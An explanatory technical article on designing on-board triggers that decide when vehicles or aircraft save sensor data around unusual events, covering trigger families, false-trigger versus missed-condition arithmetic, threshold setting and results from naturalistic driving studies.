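# Choosing on-board triggers for recording unusual operating conditions

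## What is a recording trigger, and what is it meant to catch?

A recording trigger is a rule, running on board a vehicle or aircraft, that decides from current data whether to save the data from the seconds around a given moment. Vehicles that use machine-learned perception or control carry cameras, radar, lidar (laser scanners that measure distance) and many internal sensors, which produce far more data than a developer can store, send or look at. Most of it shows ordinary driving, which developers already have plenty of. The trigger has to pick out the events they have too little data on, as they happen. These include near-collisions, malfunctions and novel conditions, which are situations that the model's training and test data did not cover, whether or not the model handles them well.

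In an early and simple example, more than 100 taxis carried recorders between 2006 and 2015 that saved 15 seconds of video whenever braking exceeded 0.5 G, half the acceleration of gravity. *Drive Video Analysis for the Detection of Traffic Near-Miss Incidents* (Kataoka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) turned the results into a database. If a cyclist swung out of a side street and the driver braked hard, the recorder would save the incident. It would discard hours of queues and empty streets, but it would also miss a mattress in the road if the driver saw it early and steered around it without braking.

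### From sensor stream to reviewed clip

The recorder receives a continuous stream of camera frames, radar and lidar returns, and signals such as speed and brake pressure from the vehicle's internal network. It keeps the most recent seconds in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory where new data overwrites the oldest once the block is full. The trigger checks the data in real time because it is soon overwritten. When the trigger fires, the recorder copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps recording for a set time. The recording window is the whole saved stretch, from before and after the trigger fired.

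Engineers often need the data from before the trigger. *Data Logging in Autonomous Driving Easily Leads to Huge Efforts*, a post by dSPACE, which sells recording equipment for test vehicles, gives the example of a driver-assistance function that brakes too late for an obstacle. The frames that could explain the delay, in which the obstacle was already visible but the detector had not yet reported it, come before the brake signal. A recorder that started at the brake signal would miss them.

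*Smart Surveillance* (2024) gives a short algorithm for saving footage from before and after a trigger fires. It was written for fixed cameras but applies equally to a car. To keep *a* seconds of history at *r* frames per second, the buffer needs room for *a* × *r* frames, so one second at 30 frames per second takes 30 slots. After the trigger fires, recording continues until two seconds have passed without another firing. A trigger that flickers on and off around its threshold therefore produces one continuous clip instead of many short ones.

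Window lengths vary. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes dashcams that save about 40 seconds when a motion sensor registers hard braking or sudden acceleration, with the event usually near the middle. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a draft UN amendment with an image window of seven seconds on either side of the triggering event. Seven seconds is probably enough for collisions, because in the Nexar clips the time between the first moment an attentive person could see the danger and the event itself averaged 1.6 seconds and never exceeded 4.5. But neither window would capture the start of a slower cause, such as a lens that has been fogging over for ten minutes.

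People then review what the recorder saved. Nexar's annotators sorted hundreds of thousands of clips into collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. Kataoka and colleagues' taxis yielded more than 60,000 videos, and annotators classed just over 5,000 of them, about one in twelve, as near-misses. They left out cases of intermediate risk, so the share with some real danger was higher. A recording that shows no event of the kind sought is a false trigger, and reviewers can count false triggers because each one leaves a clip to check.

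The opposite error is a missed condition, a novel condition that occurred but went unrecorded. Missed conditions can't be counted from the archive because they don't appear in it, and nobody can recover them once the buffer has overwritten them. A search of stored data, by contrast, can be repeated. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how Waymo, the robotaxi operator, searched driving data it already held for rare and difficult situations. An automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers accepted 30% of that, which left 0.03%. If Waymo's engineers later think of a better criterion, they can search the same data again, whereas an on-board trigger has only one chance to save each moment. Even a saved clip may be deleted later. The recorder in Yao and Atkins's *The Smart Black Box* (2019) gives each buffer a value and deletes the least valuable when storage runs short.

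### The rule written as a formula

Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, give a formal definition that is general enough for every trigger discussed here. It builds up in steps:

- A scene is a finite set of elements, S = {e₁, …, e_N}. Each element has a semantic property (what it is) and a spatial one (where it is).
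- The vehicle state is a set of internal signals, V = {v₁, …, v_m}, each with a type, a value and a unit.
- The situation is the latest version of both together, S ∪ V.
- A predicate is a yes-or-no test on the situation, P = ψ(f(S ∪ V)). The function f extracts one value and ψ checks it against a condition.
- A trigger is a Boolean combination of predicates, T = Ψ(P₁, …, P_n), which joins them with AND and NOT.

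dSPACE offers two conditions as separate examples, a truck closer than 30 meters and a speed above 20 km/h. Joined, they make a rule with one predicate on the scene and one on the vehicle state:

T = (distance to nearest truck < 30 m) AND (own speed > 20 km/h)

For the second predicate, f reads the speed signal and ψ compares it with 20. If the rule fired all day in the company's own truck yard, an engineer could add a third predicate, NOT (position inside the yard). In Reis and colleagues' system, several such triggers run in parallel and feed an OR gate, so if any of them is true, the logger stores the current data and records which triggers were active.

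The output of f can also be a numerical score, such as a model's confidence or the distance between an image and the training data. In that case, ψ compares the score with a threshold. The choice of threshold determines how many false triggers the developer accepts in exchange for fewer missed conditions.

A predicate can only test what f extracts. Reis and colleagues tried their triggers on 35 hand-labeled road images, with requests such as "more than 5 cars" or pedestrians in snow, and reached a recall of 0.66, meaning that the triggers found about two thirds of what they should have. Thirty-five images are too few to give that figure much weight. Their explanation, that performance mostly reflected the underlying object detectors, matters more. A rule about trucks can't fire when the detector misses the truck. And nobody can write a predicate for an object that nobody has thought of, which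 is a serious limitation when the goal is to find novelty.

### The operational design domain

Many triggers define "normal" by the operational design domain (ODD), which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) describes as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function" (ADS stands for automated driving system). These conditions can include weather, place, time of day, traffic and the road. A standard vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings.

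Aviation has a concept similar to the ODD, the flight envelope, which is the set of altitude and airspeed combinations at which an aircraft may fly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) divides the limits of an ODD into environmental ones (temperature, wind, image brightness), operational ones (altitude, speed, pitch) and system health, such as whether the system must still work after a sensor has failed. It also notes that each layer of a system has its own ODD. In its example, the component responsible for takeoff must cover speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too little training data on takeoffs below sea level, so the machine-learned model inside that component gets a narrower domain that begins at sea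 level. A takeoff from an airfield below sea level can therefore be inside the component's ODD but outside the model's. Anyone who sets a trigger to fire "outside the ODD" has to decide which ODD they mean.

### Four things that "unusual" can mean

Some situations are merely rare. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a thousand nine-second driving scenarios and counts those at night as "long-tail" because 88% of the scenarios take place by day. It includes lane changes and overtaking for similar reasons. A driving model will normally have trained on plenty of such situations. The nearest aeronautical categories are the edge case, where one parameter is exactly at its limit, and the feasible corner case, where limits meet at a corner of the domain. These terms describe a situation's position in the ODD, not its frequency, but here too the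 designers know about the situation and require the model to handle it.

A situation can also be new even when every stated condition holds. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" only for a narrow version of this, in which data fits the ODD only because the ODD omits a relevant parameter. Their example is a takeoff at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet. Both values are within limits, but the air is warmer than in the training data and the ODD ignores air temperature, so the model gives the response suited to Mach 0.225. They warn that monitoring in operation may be unable to detect such data, because if anyone had known how to detect it, the relevant feature would already be an ODD parameter. This argument is convincing for a monitor that reads only the declared parameters, but weaker for one that reads something else, such as a thermometer or the raw camera image. Novel conditions in the wider sense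 include anything the training and test data did not cover, such as the mattress in the road, and some of these look unusual enough to be detected by a score computed from the image.

Other situations, called outliers in the aeronautical scheme, lie outside the ODD altogether. For instance, heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, and if the designers considered only lighter aircraft, the first cargo flights will reveal a gap in the requirements. Similarly, the freeway feature described above leaves its ODD when the vehicle reaches a construction zone. Outliers are easy to detect if the vehicle measures the parameter that has crossed its limit.

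Finally, the operating conditions may be ordinary but the data wrong. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "inlier" for erroneous data that lands inside the domain, as when a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. The corrupted point looks like normal takeoff data, so they suggest cross-checking it against an independent source. A camera that has slipped a few degrees on its mount causes the same problem. A sensor that fails outright is easier to detect, since a simple range check will catch a reading of zero or a black frame.

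None of these four meanings is a measure of danger, although official definitions sometimes mix unusual conditions with dangerous ones. The European Commission's "critical scenarios" include unexpected conditions of very low probability as well as heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras, all grouped as events that lead to emergency operation. When designing triggers, it helps to keep rarity, novelty and danger separate. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a Tesla patent (Karpathy, 2025), includes a bicycle strapped to the back of a car among its examples of images worth collecting. A model that has never seen one may mistake it for a cyclist riding very close to the bumper. Nobody brakes, so an accelerometer registers nothing, but a trigger that responds to unfamiliar images has some chance of saving it. In the case of the taxi and the cyclist from the side street, every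 object in the picture is familiar, the weather is fine and the road is inside any reasonable ODD. A trigger for unfamiliar images has no reason to fire, but the accelerometer detects the event at once.

### Five families, and what they compare

Most recording triggers use one of five kinds of signal. Movement triggers fire on hard braking, swerving or a jolt. Operational design domain (ODD) checks compare measured conditions with the limits of the approved domain. Disagreement triggers fire when the outputs of two sensors or two models conflict, or when a model's output conflicts with what the driver did. The comparison with the driver can be made in shadow mode, in which a model runs on live data without controlling the vehicle. Uncertainty triggers use predictive uncertainty, a number computed from a model's outputs that measures how uncertain its prediction is. Out-of-distribution (OOD)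 triggers use a score for how far an input lies from a reference set, usually the training data.

Karpathy's patent describes a method that differs from all five. Engineers train a small classifier on perhaps a hundred or a thousand pictures of, for example, tires lying on roads, and send it to the fleet by wireless update. The classifier takes the driving network's intermediate results as input, and the car uploads images that score above a threshold. Extra conditions limit repetition, for example by allowing at most one capture every 30 minutes and none in the first 20 minutes of a drive. People later discard the images without tires. This is an efficient way to collect more examples of something already identified, but the classifier needs examples to train on, so the method cannot find something for the first time.

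*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) classifies triggers by the information they use. A data-intrinsic trigger evaluates each sample on its own and returns true or false, T_I: Ω → {true, false}, where Ω is the space of possible inputs. It may apply a rule to raw signals, as a braking threshold does; detect a recognizable concept, as the tire classifier does; or respond to an error, a gap between expected and observed behavior, as in shadow mode. A dataset-specific trigger takes both the sample and an existing dataset D and returns a number, T_D: D × Ω → ℝ, so the same clip can be valuable to one dataset and redundant in another.

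Reis and colleagues observe that in practice most OOD scores do not belong in the dataset-specific group, even though they measure distance from a dataset. Developers fit the scoring model once, on historical data, and then install it unchanged, so on the road it treats each sample much as a fixed rule would. The same is true of uncertainty computed from a fixed model. In their usual form, all five families therefore evaluate each moment without using what the fleet has saved since, although some triggers do adapt to the stored collection. If a new kind of delivery robot appears in a city, a fixed OOD trigger that records it on the first day will keep recording it until somebody updates the reference set.

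## How are false triggers and missed conditions weighed against each other?

Four quantities describe the trade-off between false triggers and missed conditions:

- Recall (R) is the share of novel conditions that the trigger records.
- The false-trigger rate (F) is the share of ordinary clips that the trigger records.
- The base rate (π) is how often novel conditions occur among all clips.
- Precision (P) is the share of recordings that show a novel condition.

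Recall and the false-trigger rate are properties of the trigger at a particular threshold, whereas the base rate depends on the roads and the training data. In other fields, recall is also called the true-positive rate or, in particle physics, the efficiency, and the false-trigger rate is called the false-positive rate.

### Why most recordings show nothing new

Bayes' rule gives precision from the other three. Among N clips, πN are novel, and the trigger records RπN of them. The remaining (1 − π)N are ordinary, and the trigger records F(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the novel recordings by all recordings cancels N:

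P = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

A car that drives two hours a day produces 720 ten-second clips. If 1 clip in 10,000 is novel, a trigger with 90% recall and a 1% false-trigger rate saves about 7.2 ordinary clips a day and one novel clip about every 15 days. Its precision is only about 0.9%, so a reviewer has to watch about 111 ordinary clips for each novel one.

The base rate assumed here is not extreme. Waymo's search for *WOD-E2E* data kept 3 of every 10,000 miles, and some of those show construction zones or awkward intersections that a driving model may well have encountered before.

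The same car with different triggers gives these results:

| Recall | False-trigger rate | Ordinary clips saved | Novel clips saved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 7.2 a day | one every 15 days | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 7.2 a day | one every 14 days | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.7 a day | one every 15 days | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.009% | one every 15 days | one every 15 days | 50% |

Perfect recall would barely change precision, but cutting the false-trigger rate tenfold would multiply precision by nine. For half the recordings to be novel, the trigger could fire on only about 1 in 11,000 ordinary clips.

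Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did this arithmetic for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. In the example, there are two intrusions a day, each affecting ten of a million log records. A detector that caught all of those records would still need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all. Axelsson did not measure this effect, and it applies only partly to recording triggers, because a clip reviewer works through a queue and doesn't have to respond to an alarm. Low precision therefore mainly wastes the reviewer's hours, although someone who has just watched a hundred dull clips may well pass over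 the next one.

False-trigger rates far below 1% are possible, at least offline. Waymo's automated search had a rate of only about 0.075% because it flagged so few miles, even though reviewers rejected most of the miles it flagged. With that rate and 90% recall, the example car would reach a precision of about 11%. But the search ran on stored data and could use automatic labels for objects, tracks and maps, as well as multimodal language models.

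Precision can be far higher in a test than on the road, because developers often build test sets with a much larger share of novel clips than a car would meet. On a set that is half novel and half ordinary, the example trigger has a precision of 99%. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) gives the formula P = R / (R + F/r), where r is the ratio of novel to ordinary clips. Anyone who knows R and F from the test can use it to estimate precision at the ratio expected on the road. Williams tried this on simulated data, using results from a balanced test set to predict precision at a ratio of 1 to 10, and the prediction agreed well with the measured curve. The formula assumes that R and F stay the same, but a false-trigger rate measured on sunny test clips may not hold in winter.

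### What a single score can hide

Developers often compare triggers by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-trigger rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel clip scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Neither axis depends on the base rate, so the area doesn't either. It can therefore be high even when most recordings are ordinary. The example trigger's recordings are 99% ordinary, yet any ROC curve without dips that passes through its point has an area of at least 0.945. The area also covers false-trigger rates from 0 to 100%, while a car that can save only two clips a day will never operate at a rate above 0.3%.

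Average precision is more sensitive to this problem. To compute it, rank all clips by score, take the precision among the clips down to each novel one, and average those values:

AP = (1/K) × Σ (precision down to the rank of each novel clip), where K is the number of novel clips

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, includes a simulation with few positive cases in which the ROC area is 0.95 but the average precision is only 0.32.

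Average precision means little without the base rate, which is roughly what a random ranking would score. *Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026) tested a novelty score that reached an average precision of 0.29 on a set where 24% of clips were worth reviewing, barely above chance. On the example car, 0.29 would be about 2,900 times chance.

Many machine-learning papers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to choose it. They prove that swapping an ordinary clip with a novel one ranked just below it raises the area under the ROC curve by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve more near the top.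 The choice of metric should therefore depend on which mistakes the user cares about. Average precision suits a developer with a small recording budget, who sees only the top of the ranking. It is less suitable for a developer who most fears missed conditions, because it gives little weight to novel clips with low scores.

They also prove that, when novel cases are much more common in one group than in another, the precision-recall area favors improvements in the first group. If a fleet meets most of its novel conditions on city streets, choosing triggers by average precision could therefore select one that works well in cities but poorly on freeways. Reporting results separately for each road type would reveal this.

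*Resolving power* (2023) notes that measured precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and the classes are very unequal in size. A test set of 100,000 clips with the example's base rate would contain about ten novel ones, so a few clips ranked high by chance could decide which of two triggers looks better.

### Setting the threshold from a budget

A developer who knows the recording budget can set a threshold without knowing the base rate or labeling any clips. If the example car can save two clips a day out of 720, the trigger should fire on the top 0.28% of scores. The developer could, for example, log the scores from a month of driving, which gives 21,600 values, and put the threshold just below the 60th highest. Since nearly all clips are ordinary, this also fixes the false-trigger rate at about 0.28%.

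Recall remains unknown, and the budget limits precision. The car encounters 0.072 novel clips a day, so if it saves two clips a day, at most 3.6% of them can be novel. Saving fewer clips can raise precision, but a trigger that saved only one clip a year, correctly chosen, would have 100% precision and miss about 25 novel conditions. Precision is therefore a poor target by itself. It is fairer to compare triggers by their recall when each saves the same number of clips.

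Particle physicists set thresholds this way on a much larger scale. At the Large Hadron Collider, protons collide 40 million times a second inside the CMS detector, but the experiment can store only about a thousand of these events a second. The first selection stage can pass on at most 100,000 a second, and *The CMS trigger system* (CMS Collaboration, 2016) describes how operators adjust the thresholds to the beam intensity to stay within that limit. *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026) compares two versions of an anomaly trigger called AXOL1TL at equal total rates. The newer version had higher recall for most of the hypothetical signals tested.

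The developer can also use several thresholds at once. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) reports running AXOL1TL at five thresholds, from "very loose" to "very tight". The experiment stored minimal information about events above the middle threshold and fully reconstructed those above the tightest. A car could similarly keep low-resolution video of moderately unusual moments and save all its lidar and radar data only for the most unusual ones.

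Setting a threshold from last month's scores assumes that this month's driving is similar. A week of snow may push many scores above the threshold and use up the budget. If the engineer then raises the threshold, the car may miss something new that happens on a snowy road. Even ordinary maneuvers can shift scores. In *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019) measured a driving model's uncertainty in a simulator. On empty roads in the town where the model had trained, the median was 0.69 when the car followed a road and 0.87 when it turned right. With a single threshold, turns would take up much of the budget. The ROC curves also differed between driving commands, and the researchers concluded that each command needs its own threshold.

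### Counting events instead of frames

A trigger usually evaluates every frame, but a developer wants events. If a strange vehicle stays in view for 40 seconds at ten frames a second, it appears in 400 frames. A trigger that fires on just one of them still saves the event, so its recall is 100% by event but only 0.25% by frame. Per-frame rates can also mislead for false triggers. At a false-trigger rate of 0.1% per frame, the trigger would fire on about 72 of the 72,000 frames the example car produces each day. If those firings were scattered through the day, they would fall in nearly a tenth of all clips, but if they all came from one stretch of low sun, they might fall in only one or two.

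To count events, the developer has to decide which firings belong together. Yao and Atkins keep a buffer open for up to three seconds after the last interesting frame, in case another follows, and close it after a minute at the latest. The developer also has to decide how far a firing can be from an event and still count as correct. Cui and colleagues, who wanted to predict driving errors such as collisions, counted a warning as correct if it came within 3, 5 or 10 time steps (roughly one to three seconds) before the error. With a shorter window, more of the same warnings counted as false, so a false-trigger rate means little unless the developer also states the window.

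A persistence rule reduces brief false firings by requiring the signal to last. It may require several high scores in a row or, as in Cui and colleagues' system, a high sum of scores over a short window. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false firing, requiring three in a row would cut that to one in a million, but neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the real gain is much smaller. Persistence also misses events that last only a frame or two. The delay does no harm as long as the ring buffer covers more time than the rule waits. Hysteresis uses a higher threshold to start an event and a lower one to end it, so that a score hovering around one value doesn't start a new event every second.

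*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports tests of a monitor meant to anticipate conflicts with other road users. In 5.86 minutes of driving without conflicts, the first version fired nine times and the improved version fired twice, or 0.34 times a minute. Allowing the monitor to abstain accounted for the whole reduction, while hysteresis mainly kept the warning steady once it was on. Two firings are too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate the monitor would produce about 41 false triggers in two hours. The test ran at two cycles a second, while other recordings ran at ten. Because the smoothing was set by number of cycles, it lasted five times longer in this test and made the monitor harder to set off. Engineers should therefore specify persistence in seconds rather than cycles.

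Dead time is a period in which the system cannot record a new event. *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020) uses the term for recording time lost while the electronics are busy, but a designer can also impose dead time on purpose, as with the 30-minute gap between captures in Karpathy's Tesla patent. Imposed dead time is a crude way to stay within a budget. Suppose the example trigger's 7.2 false triggers a day fall at random, about one every 17 minutes of driving, and each one blocks the trigger for the next 30 minutes of driving. The trigger is then blocked 64% of the time, and recall falls from 90% to about 32%. A one-minute dead time would block the trigger for only about 6% of the driving time and would still remove most repeats of the same event. For a tighter budget, raising the threshold is usually better because it discards the lowest-scoring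 clips, while dead time discards whatever comes next, regardless of score.

### Estimating what the trigger missed

After a year, the example car's archive holds about 24 novel clips and 2,600 ordinary ones. Reviewers can compute precision from those numbers but not recall, because a trigger with 9% recall would leave the same archive if novel conditions were ten times as common. The Waymo figure similarly counts only the long-tail driving that the automated search found, so the true share could be higher.

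The remedy is a random recording stream, a few clips that the car saves at random times regardless of any score. CMS has long done something similar. The planned trigger tables in *The CMS High Level Trigger* set aside about 1,000 events a second for calibration, chosen with as little bias as possible, out of totals of 16,000 and 33,500. Gandrakota trained AXOL1TL on half of a dataset collected without any trigger and tested it on the other half.

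If reviewers find no novel clips among n random ones, they can still put an upper limit on the base rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, reviewers would find at least one novel clip more than 95% of the time. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, they therefore need about 30,000 random clips with nothing novel in them, or 83 hours of video. One car saving one random clip a day would take 82 years to collect them, but a fleet of 10,000 cars needs only three clips from each.

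The developer can bound the misses by checking only random clips on which the trigger didn't fire. If 30,000 of these contain nothing novel, then at most about 1 unrecorded clip in 10,000 is novel, with 95% confidence. The example trigger records 0.9 novel clips per 10,000, so its recall is at least 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.0), or just under half. Its true recall is 90%, but showing anything close to that would take several times as many clips. With a random stream of realistic size, the developer can therefore detect a trigger that misses most novel conditions but can't confirm that a trigger is excellent.

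Drug-safety researchers use the same bound for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. For recording triggers, thoroughness depends first on whether a reviewer would recognize a novel condition in a ten-second clip. If reviewers overlook half of the novel conditions, the bound doubles. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule also works for subgroups. With only 600 random clips from snowy roads, the bound for snow is 1 in 200, however large the whole sample is. The same review describes regulatory guidance against estimating how often a side effect occurs from reports that doctors and patients choose to send in. A triggered archive has the same defect, since a clip enters it only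 if something prompted the recording.

### When a recording is worth its cost

A budget tells the developer how many clips to save, but not whether the budget is the right size. For that, let p be the probability that a clip is novel given its score, V the value of capturing a novel clip, and C the cost of storing, sending and reviewing any clip. Recording gains pV on average and costs C, so the rule is:

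record when p × V > C, or equivalently when p > C/V

Suppose that each clip costs $2 and a novel one is worth $500. The car should record any clip with more than a 0.4% chance of being novel. The example trigger, with a precision of 0.9%, costs about $224 per novel clip and so pays for itself. But 0.9% is an average over all clips above the threshold. Those just above it may have only about a 0.1% chance of being novel, and recording them loses money. The engineer should raise the threshold until the least promising clip recorded has a 0.4% chance.

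The rule needs a probability, p, but most trigger scores are not probabilities. Developers can estimate p by sorting reviewed clips into bands of similar score and counting the novel ones in each band. This estimate holds only for the base rate at which they collected the clips. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out that no threshold is ideal at every base rate. If the example car moves to a country where novel conditions are ten times as common, the same trigger's precision rises from 0.9% to about 8%, and many clips that were not worth recording before the move become worth recording.

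C is fairly easy to work out from storage, data and wage bills, but V is much harder. Yao and Atkins note that no standard procedure exists for measuring the value of driving data, and they use rarity instead. Their recorder assigns an event a value of −log₂ of its probability, scaled so that a crash counts as 1. In their simulated highway traffic, hard braking gets 0.37 and an ordinary frame 0.009. Rarity wasn't enough even in this simple setting, because when another car cuts in, a very large gap is as unusual as a very small one, but only the small gap is of interest. They therefore designed the formula to give high values only to small gaps.

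A recording's value also depends on what the developer already has. Reis and colleagues define the value of a new sample as how far it would move the dataset toward a stated target, such as a better balance between day and night. The thousandth clip of a delivery robot is then worth far less than the first. *Behavior Forests* (2024) demonstrates the effect with a recorder that learns which driving behavior it has already seen. Over five runs through the same 5,973 rides, the share it recorded fell from 8.9% to zero.

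The most direct measure of a recording's value is how much a model improves after training on the selected data, but this can only be measured long after the decision to record, and the results vary. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a model started with a driving score of 72.0. Adding randomly chosen data raised the score to 72.8, while adding the same amount of data chosen for high uncertainty lowered it to 70.8. The best selection method raised it to 77.4. By contrast, Cui and colleagues had found that adding the most uncertain recordings in their simulator gave a 68% success rate at intersections in the training town, compared with 52% for a random selection of the same size. Some clips are also valuable without improving any model, for instance as test cases or as evidence of why a crash happened.

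One practical response is to limit how much extra data a trigger records without first establishing how useful that data will be. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the experiment's two anomaly triggers selected more than four billion events in 2024, and that events no other trigger would have kept made up less than 1% of the first stage's output. Physicists accepted this extra data before they had searched it for anything new.

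## What do hard braking and other sudden movements reveal?

The simplest recording triggers fire when a vehicle moves abruptly. They need an accelerometer and a turn-rate sensor, and sometimes a radar, but no machine-learned model. *Scaling curation for fleet data*, a blog post from the driving-data labeling company Kognic, lists hard braking and heavy steering as typical on-board triggers. Most of the evidence on how well these triggers work comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit volunteers' vehicles with cameras and sensors and record months of everyday driving.

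### Signals and thresholds

Longitudinal acceleration covers speeding up and braking, and engineers usually state it in g (1 g is 9.8 m/s²). A car that brakes at 0.5 g loses about 11 mph every second. Lateral acceleration is the sideways equivalent. Yaw rate is how fast the vehicle rotates about its vertical axis, in degrees per second. A high yaw rate alone is weak evidence of an unusual event, since a right-angle turn taken in five seconds averages 18 degrees per second. Yaw triggers therefore activate when the vehicle swings one way and then quickly back, as when a driver dodges something and returns to the lane.

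Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before the vehicle would hit the object ahead if neither changed speed:

TTC = d / v

Here d is the gap and v the closing speed, so a gap of 30 meters closing at 15 m/s gives 2 seconds. The formula fails when a car 20 meters ahead, traveling at the same speed, suddenly brakes. At that instant the closing speed is zero and the formula predicts no collision at all. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, also use an enhanced version that includes a, the rate at which the closing speed is growing. It is the smallest positive t that solves

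d − v·t − ½·a·t² = 0

If the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², this version gives 3.2 seconds.

Three American sources show how much thresholds differ. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) followed about 100 cars around Washington, DC, for a year each. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) describes SHRP 2, a later study of about 3,400 drivers at six sites. *Naturalistic Driving Events* (Knipling, 2015) lists the criteria used in studies of heavy trucks.

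| Signal | 100-Car study | SHRP 2 | Truck studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.6 g, or less if TTC is short | 0.65 g, or 0.3 g on freeways | 0.35 g above 15 mph |
| Lateral acceleration | 0.7 g | 0.75 g for 0.2 s | – |
| Yaw rate | 4°/s each way within 3 s | 8°/s each way within 0.75 s, above 30 mph | – |
| Time to collision | 4 s or less, with braking of at least 0.4 g | – | under 1.85 s, within 150 feet |

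The 100-Car study's TTC trigger was in effect a lower braking threshold that applied only when the car was closing on something. The truck version doesn't require braking, which matters when software is driving.

Thresholds do not transfer well between vehicles. Dingus and colleagues based their early estimates on truck data, then found that car drivers brake, accelerate and steer far more variably than truck drivers. Commercial products set their own thresholds. Samsara, which supplies cameras to vehicle fleets, defines a harsh brake as a loss of at least 16 mph in 2 seconds or less, an average of about 0.36 g. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* cites a study that counted near-crashes from only 1.5 m/s² (0.15 g) of longitudinal acceleration combined with 1 m/s² sideways, and warns that the number of near-crashes found in the same driving data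 depends on the definition. A rate of hard-braking events per thousand miles therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the threshold.

### What the 100-Car study found

The cars in the 100-Car study recorded continuously over about two million miles, and the researchers applied their triggers to the stored data afterwards. Trained reviewers then watched the video around each trigger and marked the trigger valid if the video showed a safety-relevant event. Sudweeks (2015) reports in *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* that about 20 thresholds produced more than 120,000 triggers, of which about 11,500 were valid. Because one event can set off several triggers, the valid triggers came from 9,123 events: 68 crashes, 760 near-crashes and 8,295 milder conflicts.

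Three thresholds produced most of the triggers. Precision is the share of triggers that were valid, and the last column shows the share of all 9,123 events that only that trigger found.

| Trigger | Valid | Invalid | Precision | Events found by it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | 3,675 | 7,937 | 31.6% | 15.8% |
| Forward time to collision | 5,371 | 25,536 | 17.4% | 33.2% |
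| Yaw rate | 1,651 | 84,648 | 1.9% | 17.1% |

Dropping the yaw rate trigger would have removed 64% of all the invalid triggers, but it would also have lost about 1,560 events, slightly more than dropping the braking trigger would have. Among 620 valid yaw triggers that fired without any other trigger, there were 5 crashes and 51 near-crashes, almost exactly the same proportions as in the full set of events.

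A fairer way to compare triggers is to divide the number of clips each one sends to reviewers by the number of events that only it finds. The result is about 8 clips per event for braking, 10 for time to collision and 55 for yaw rate. But one vehicle produced about 65,000 of the yaw triggers, and Sudweeks attributes such excessive counts to faulty hardware or data rather than risky driving. If that vehicle contributed few real events, removing it cuts the yaw figure to about 14 clips per event, not much worse than the other two. Dingus and colleagues found that a reviewer could sort about 50 clips an hour, so reviewing that vehicle's yaw triggers would take about 1,300 hours. A fleet operator should count triggers per vehicle, and repair or mute the outliers, before judging the trigger.

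Some noisy triggers are worth removing. The study's "side blinker" trigger produced 3 valid triggers out of 3,848, so removing it could have lost at most three events. A trigger's value depends on how many events it finds that the others miss.

SHRP 2 used stricter thresholds and filtered noise out of the yaw signal, but its results were similar. Reviewers confirmed a crash, near-crash or milder conflict in 22% of braking triggers, 3% of yaw triggers and 2% of lateral-acceleration triggers. The figure was 8% for the freeway braking trigger, which had a much lower threshold of 0.3 g. The main braking trigger had lower precision than the 100-Car braking trigger despite a higher threshold. This may be because it did not check whether the car was closing on anything, but the studies also differed in their vehicles and definitions.

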